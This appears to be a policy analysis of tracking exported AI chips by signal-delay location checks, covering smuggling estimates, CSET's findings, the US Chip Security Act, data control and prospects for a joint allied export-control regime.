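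Schumacher also points out that most chips cannot carry security functions. Microcontrollers, microprocessors and memory chips that keep data without power can do so in principle, but they make up only about 20% to 30% of the market. Sensors, power chips and simple transistors, such as those Nexperia makes, lack the computing power and memory. Giving every chip a tamper-proof identity would usually cost too much. Printing a unique mark on the package would be cheaper, but it would catch misuse reliably only if the whole industry shared a global database.

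His third objection is that one label would hide different aims. Governments want to control exports, protect data, avoid depending on subsidised Chinese suppliers and keep their own chip industries profitable. These aims need different levels of certainty. Schumacher suggests that 80% compliance might be enough for a trade measure, while an export control agency might want 95% and a weapons programme even more. A defence ministry can pay for a fully controlled supply chain, but this would not be commercially viable for an American electronics company he cites, which has 200 suppliers at 600 sites.

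Two allies could therefore promise to support trusted chips and later find that one had meant cybersecurity and the other a ban on Chinese imports. Schumacher would rather they agree on specific goals, improve their existing tools and involve industry early.

### A narrower rule for AI chips

The strongest reply is that a rule could apply only to AI processors. These chips can carry security functions, and they sell for tens of thousands of dollars each, so an extra function would add little to the price. A location check also applies to exports. A government could license a sale to a Malaysian data centre on condition that the chips pass regular location checks, and refuse the next order if they stop passing.

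Such a condition would fill a gap. Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that export controls assume governments can check how a buyer uses a chip after the sale and detect diversion through third countries. The controls provide no way to do either.

Schumacher's objections remain convincing against a general label for trustworthy chips. They are much weaker against a single licence condition for one expensive product.

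### How many chips are smuggled

The benefit of a location check depends partly on how many chips smugglers divert. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026) reports that prosecutors and journalists have exposed more than ten schemes, but this is only a minimum. In October 2026, American authorities arrested a man on charges of sending servers worth more than $300 million to China with paperwork for Malaysia and Singapore, according to El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026).

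Estimates of the total vary widely:

- about 140,000 advanced chips in 2024, according to an estimate cited by Kellerman, in *This Chip will Self-Destruct*;
- more than 450,000 in 2024 and 2025 together, according to an estimate cited by Tavenner;
- the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100s by the end of 2025, according to a figure from the research institute Epoch AI that the blog post *Chip Smuggling* (2026) quotes.

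Epoch's figure measures computing power, so it is not directly comparable with the other two. One smuggled B200 counts as more than two H100s.

Nvidia calls smuggling a "nonfactor". In Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*, the company says recent court cases show diversion of less than 0.5%. But Epoch estimates that smuggled chips provide about a third of China's AI computing power, and possibly most of it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*.

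These claims conflict less than they seem to. Nvidia appears to be comparing known cases with its worldwide sales, while Epoch compares all smuggling, including an estimate of undetected cases, with China's much smaller stock. Nvidia says tens of millions of its processors are in use in approved countries. Half a percent of 20 million would be 100,000 chips, a small share of Nvidia's business but enough for a very large data centre.

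### Measuring distance by signal delay

The leading proposal for checking a chip's location uses the time a signal takes to reach the chip and return:

1. A trusted computer, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and returns it.
3. The server checks the signature, which identifies the chip, and records how long the answer took.
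4. The server calculates how far away the chip could possibly be.

The calculation works because no signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond:

greatest possible distance = 300 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

Suppose the server is in Singapore and the chip is supposed to be in Kuala Lumpur, about 310 km away. The chip's reply arrives 5 milliseconds after the server sends its request. Signals travel at most 300 km per millisecond, so the chip is at most 300 × 5 ÷ 2 = 750 km from Singapore. Hainan, China's southernmost province, is nearly 2,000 km away, and a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds. The timing doesn't show whether the chip is in Kuala Lumpur or on Sumatra, but it rules out Hainan and the Chinese mainland.

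Signals in optical fibre travel at only about 200 km per millisecond, according to *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location*. At that speed the limit would be 500 km. A cautious regulator would still use the speed of light, because a smuggler might send part of the signal by radio.

A smuggler can delay a signal but cannot make it travel faster than light. A chip in China therefore cannot answer fast enough to pass for one in Kuala Lumpur, as long as its secret key stays inside it. A slow answer does not prove smuggling, though, because a slow network can also delay the answer from a chip that is where it should be. If that answer takes 20 milliseconds, the timing shows only that the chip is within 3,000 km, which includes part of southern China.

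*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes the method as much less precise than GPS but harder to fake. Its low precision matters most near China. Hanoi is less than 150 km from the Chinese border, so even a server there would need an answer within a millisecond, including the time the chip takes to sign it, to show that the chip is not in China.

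### What CSET found

*Tracking AI Chips* (2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares the main ways to track chips, including physical inspections, inspections by post or video, inventory software and several electronic location methods. Only physical inspections and locating chips by signal delay met all four of the paper's criteria, which were that a method be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable.

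CSET then compared the cost of inspections and signal delay in more than 10 million simulated scenarios. Inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than signal delay, according to Tavenner, who interviewed one of the report's authors. This is good evidence about which method is more cost-effective, though the simulations depend on assumptions about smugglers. It does not show that either method is worth its cost. CSET describes the cost of location checks as "feasible but non-trivial" and warns that the checks' shortcomings have received too little attention.

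Some of the limits follow from how the method works:

- A chip that is switched off or disconnected cannot answer, and from a distance a smuggled chip looks the same as a broken one.
- Anyone who extracts a chip's secret key can make another device answer in its place.
- A chip in an approved data centre passes the test even if a Chinese company is renting it.

Suppose a million exported chips have to check in every month and 1% fail to do so because of faults or maintenance. Officials would receive 10,000 false alerts, and if smugglers took 500 chips that month, the alerts from those chips would be hard to pick out. Smugglers usually take whole servers, however, so 500 chips in one building that all stopped checking in would stand out. Someone would still have to visit the building, which is why CSET recommends combining signal checks with inspections.

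CSET therefore expects location checks to give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but not to stop it. Tavenner's interviewee says it is impossible to know how much smuggling the extra cost would deter.

Stolen keys may be a manageable problem. Ansari argues that governance hardware need not be impossible to break into, as long as tampering leaves traces that inspectors can find. Nuclear inspectors rely on a similar standard.

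### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress may soon require some kind of location check through the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025. By 4 December 2026, congressional leaders had cleared both it and the MATCH Act for inclusion in the annual defence act, but neither bill was law yet.

The bill covers advanced AI chips and computers containing them. Commerce would have to require a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted an exported chip. Eastland describes this as location tracking or inventory monitoring, so the bill would not necessarily require signal-delay checks. The version the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026 would also allow periodic audits at the buyer's site as a mechanism.

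*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026) compares that version's deadlines with those in the original bill. The table's last column assumes that the president signs the act on 20 December 2026 and that the final text keeps the committee's deadlines.

| Step | May 2025 bill | House committee text | Latest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require a security mechanism for exported chips | 180 days | One year | 20 December 2027 |
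| Require reports when a mechanism cannot rule out diversion | 180 days | One year | 20 December 2027 |
| Assess stronger mechanisms | One year | Two years | 20 December 2028 |
| Require stronger mechanisms | Mandatory if appropriate | Optional, within two years of the assessment | 20 December 2030 |

Rehman, who says she has no legal training, makes a sound practical objection to the bill's audits. The bill calls them "periodic" but does not require them to be random or unannounced, so a buyer who knows the date could borrow chips to fill empty racks. The bill also allows, but does not require, Commerce to keep a record of every exported chip's location and user.

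The committee's text applies when someone exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. The requirement therefore doesn't seem to cover chips already installed abroad until someone re-exports or transfers them.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group that includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia told him privately that it could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

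Nvidia has since made the industry's objection harder to defend. On 30 November it announced that its customers outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI computing power, known as "neoclouds", would have to use software called Fleet Intelligence. Eastland reports that the software can track processors for US government audits.

### Who would hold the data

Allied governments might accept location checks in principle but object to an American system. Under the House text, companies would report suspicious chips to BIS. If chips disappeared from a data centre near Frankfurt, US officials could know before German officials did. Germany would presumably need a separate agreement to receive the same alerts.

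CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. This would keep the data from Nvidia, which has a commercial interest in knowing how its customers use its chips. The arrangement would not satisfy a European government that objects to American control, because BIS would still choose the operator. A joint regime could let several governments certify the operator and receive its alerts.

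The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, replies that chip companies already collect far more revealing information. Operators track each processor's power use and temperature, and patterns in power use could show when a company is training a model. This is a good answer to a customer who already shares such data with Nvidia, but it is less reassuring to a government worried about what Washington could order Nvidia to do.

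### Whether buyers would trust the chip

Buyers can distrust a chip because of the same function that makes the seller's government trust it. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reports that China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia about whether location features could serve as a backdoor. Nvidia denies it. The software described in the article was an optional update that estimated a chip's location from signal delays to Nvidia's servers.

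Buyers in allied countries also worry that their chips could be disabled remotely. Some American proposals, which Kellerman discusses, would make this possible. The CAIS Action Fund says that location verification creates neither a backdoor nor a kill switch. That may be true of the current proposal, but a buyer could reasonably fear that a later law would add one. A hospital in Lyon, for example, would have much more to fear from an American official who could turn off its processors than from one who only knew which city they were in.

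Monitoring software can also create security problems. In October 2026 the Israeli security firm Lava used one of Nvidia's own monitoring tools to find 32 banned Nvidia chips in China Telecom's network, though it could not tell where the chips were. According to Tom's Hardware, outsiders can often reach this tool, sometimes without a password. That weakness helped to reveal possible smuggling, but it could also expose data centres that follow the rules.

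European certification could help, because a laboratory could test whether the location function does only what its maker claims and whether an attacker could misuse it. The American and European chip industry associations, SIA and ESIA, have asked for open access to each other's certification schemes and for international standards where possible, in their *Guiding Principles for EU-U.S. Semiconductor Standardisation Cooperation*. A shared test would be a modest but useful link between tamper security and export control. It could not remove the fear of a future American law, because a certificate covers only the product that the laboratory tested.

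### What a joint regime would need

Existing proposals would go well beyond checking chips. Rogowsky proposes a "Tech Control Alliance" with common control lists, shared licensing data and joint diplomacy to persuade other countries to take part. The alliance would be permanent and would update its controls as technology changes.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) models a proposed Secure Chips Agreement on nuclear non-proliferation. The agreement would first give each advanced chip a unique identity and create a registry of owners. It would then add records of each transfer and random audits, followed by security features in the hardware. Eventually, only countries with internationally certified rules for the most powerful AI models could import the chips. Belfield argues that tracking would be easier than in the nuclear field because many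 steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies.

To see how the pieces might fit together, suppose a German company sells 5,000 AI processors to a data centre in Malaysia:

1. German officials approve the sale on condition that the chips report their location. They enter the serial numbers in a shared registry.
2. Servers in Singapore and Kuala Lumpur check the chips every week.
3. In the third month, 600 chips in one hall stop answering. The operator alerts the German, American and Malaysian authorities.
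4. Malaysian inspectors visit the next day and find empty racks.
5. Germany refuses the buyer's next order, and so do all the other members.

Only the second and third steps depend mainly on technology. The first requires governments to agree on a list and a licence condition, the fourth requires the Malaysian government to be willing to act quickly, and the fifth requires a rule against undercutting. The table shows what chip criteria could contribute to each part of such a regime.

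| What the regime needs | Could chip criteria supply it? | What governments would still have to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Common control list | No | Which chips and machines to control |
| Common licensing policy | Partly, through a shared location condition | Which buyers and uses to refuse |
| No undercutting | No | To respect one another's refusals |
| Shared intelligence | Partly, through alerts about missing chips | To share what they know about buyers |
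| Enforcement | Partly, by giving investigators leads | Who inspects sites and punishes offenders |
| Shared cost of retaliation | No | Who pays when China punishes a member |

The gaps matter because the allies' main dispute is about lithography machines that ASML sold to China openly. Location checks don't help when allies disagree about whether a sale should have taken place.

Shared criteria could do more for relations with countries that import chips. If Malaysian cloud companies' chips passed regular location checks, BIS could offer those companies the licence exemption that American cloud companies in Malaysia can already get. This would reward a country for something it can do, much as the 2024 licence exception rewarded partners for adopting matching controls. The data centres would still have to check who was renting the chips.

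### What European chip companies want

Joris Teer of the EU Institute for Security Studies asked people in the industry about possible regimes in *Semiconductors: European Views on Four 2029 Tech Transfer Regime Scenarios* (2025). In April 2025 thirteen legal and compliance specialists from ten leading European chip companies and research organisations discussed four scenarios for January 2029:

- Extraterritorial patchwork: the United States keeps adding controls that apply to European companies.
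- Fortress Europe: a new EU body makes the final decisions on chip exports to China.
- CoCom 2.0: most EU members, the United States and Asian partners decide through a committee set up by the G7, and block almost all the types of technology that they already deny Russia.
- Grand bargain: the United States and China make a trade deal, and Washington removes the controls it has added since January 2025.

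Nine participants completed the final survey. The table gives their average scores on a scale from 0 to 10, where a higher score means more likely, more in the EU's interest, more effective or less vulnerable.

| | Patchwork | Fortress Europe | CoCom 2.0 | Grand bargain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely by January 2029 | 7.89 | 3.22 | 3.44 | 4.89 |
| In the EU's interest | 2.78 | 6.44 | 5.55 | 3.00 |
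| Keeps China's armed forces from growing stronger | 4.44 | 4.00 | 5.00 | 2.55 |
| Protects the EU from Chinese retaliation | 4.22 | 5.00 | 4.44 | 4.67 |

With nine respondents, small differences mean little. CoCom 2.0's lead over the patchwork on military effectiveness totals five points across the group, so one person could have produced it. The gap between the patchwork and Fortress Europe on the EU's interest is much larger, at about 33 points. The participants clearly disliked the future they thought most likely.

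Events since then have mostly supported their forecast. In Teer's Fortress Europe scenario, Washington tries to ban servicing of almost all chipmaking equipment in China by late 2028. In 2026, Congress was already considering restrictions on servicing, while the EU still had no central licensing body.

The companies preferred a joint regime, but they would accept stricter controls only if the rules were predictable and governments also protected European and partner markets from Chinese chips sold below market prices. Allies could provide some of that protection through a shared version of Section 5949, which would reserve government contracts for chips from a known supply chain. This import rule would then help make export controls politically acceptable, despite Schumacher's distinction between the two.

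The compensation would be uneven. Chipmakers such as Germany's Infineon could gain sales, but ASML would gain little directly because it sells chipmaking machines. Schumacher also warns that most chips enter allied markets inside finished products assembled in Asia. Governments would therefore have to trace the chips inside imported routers and cars to know whether the rule was working.
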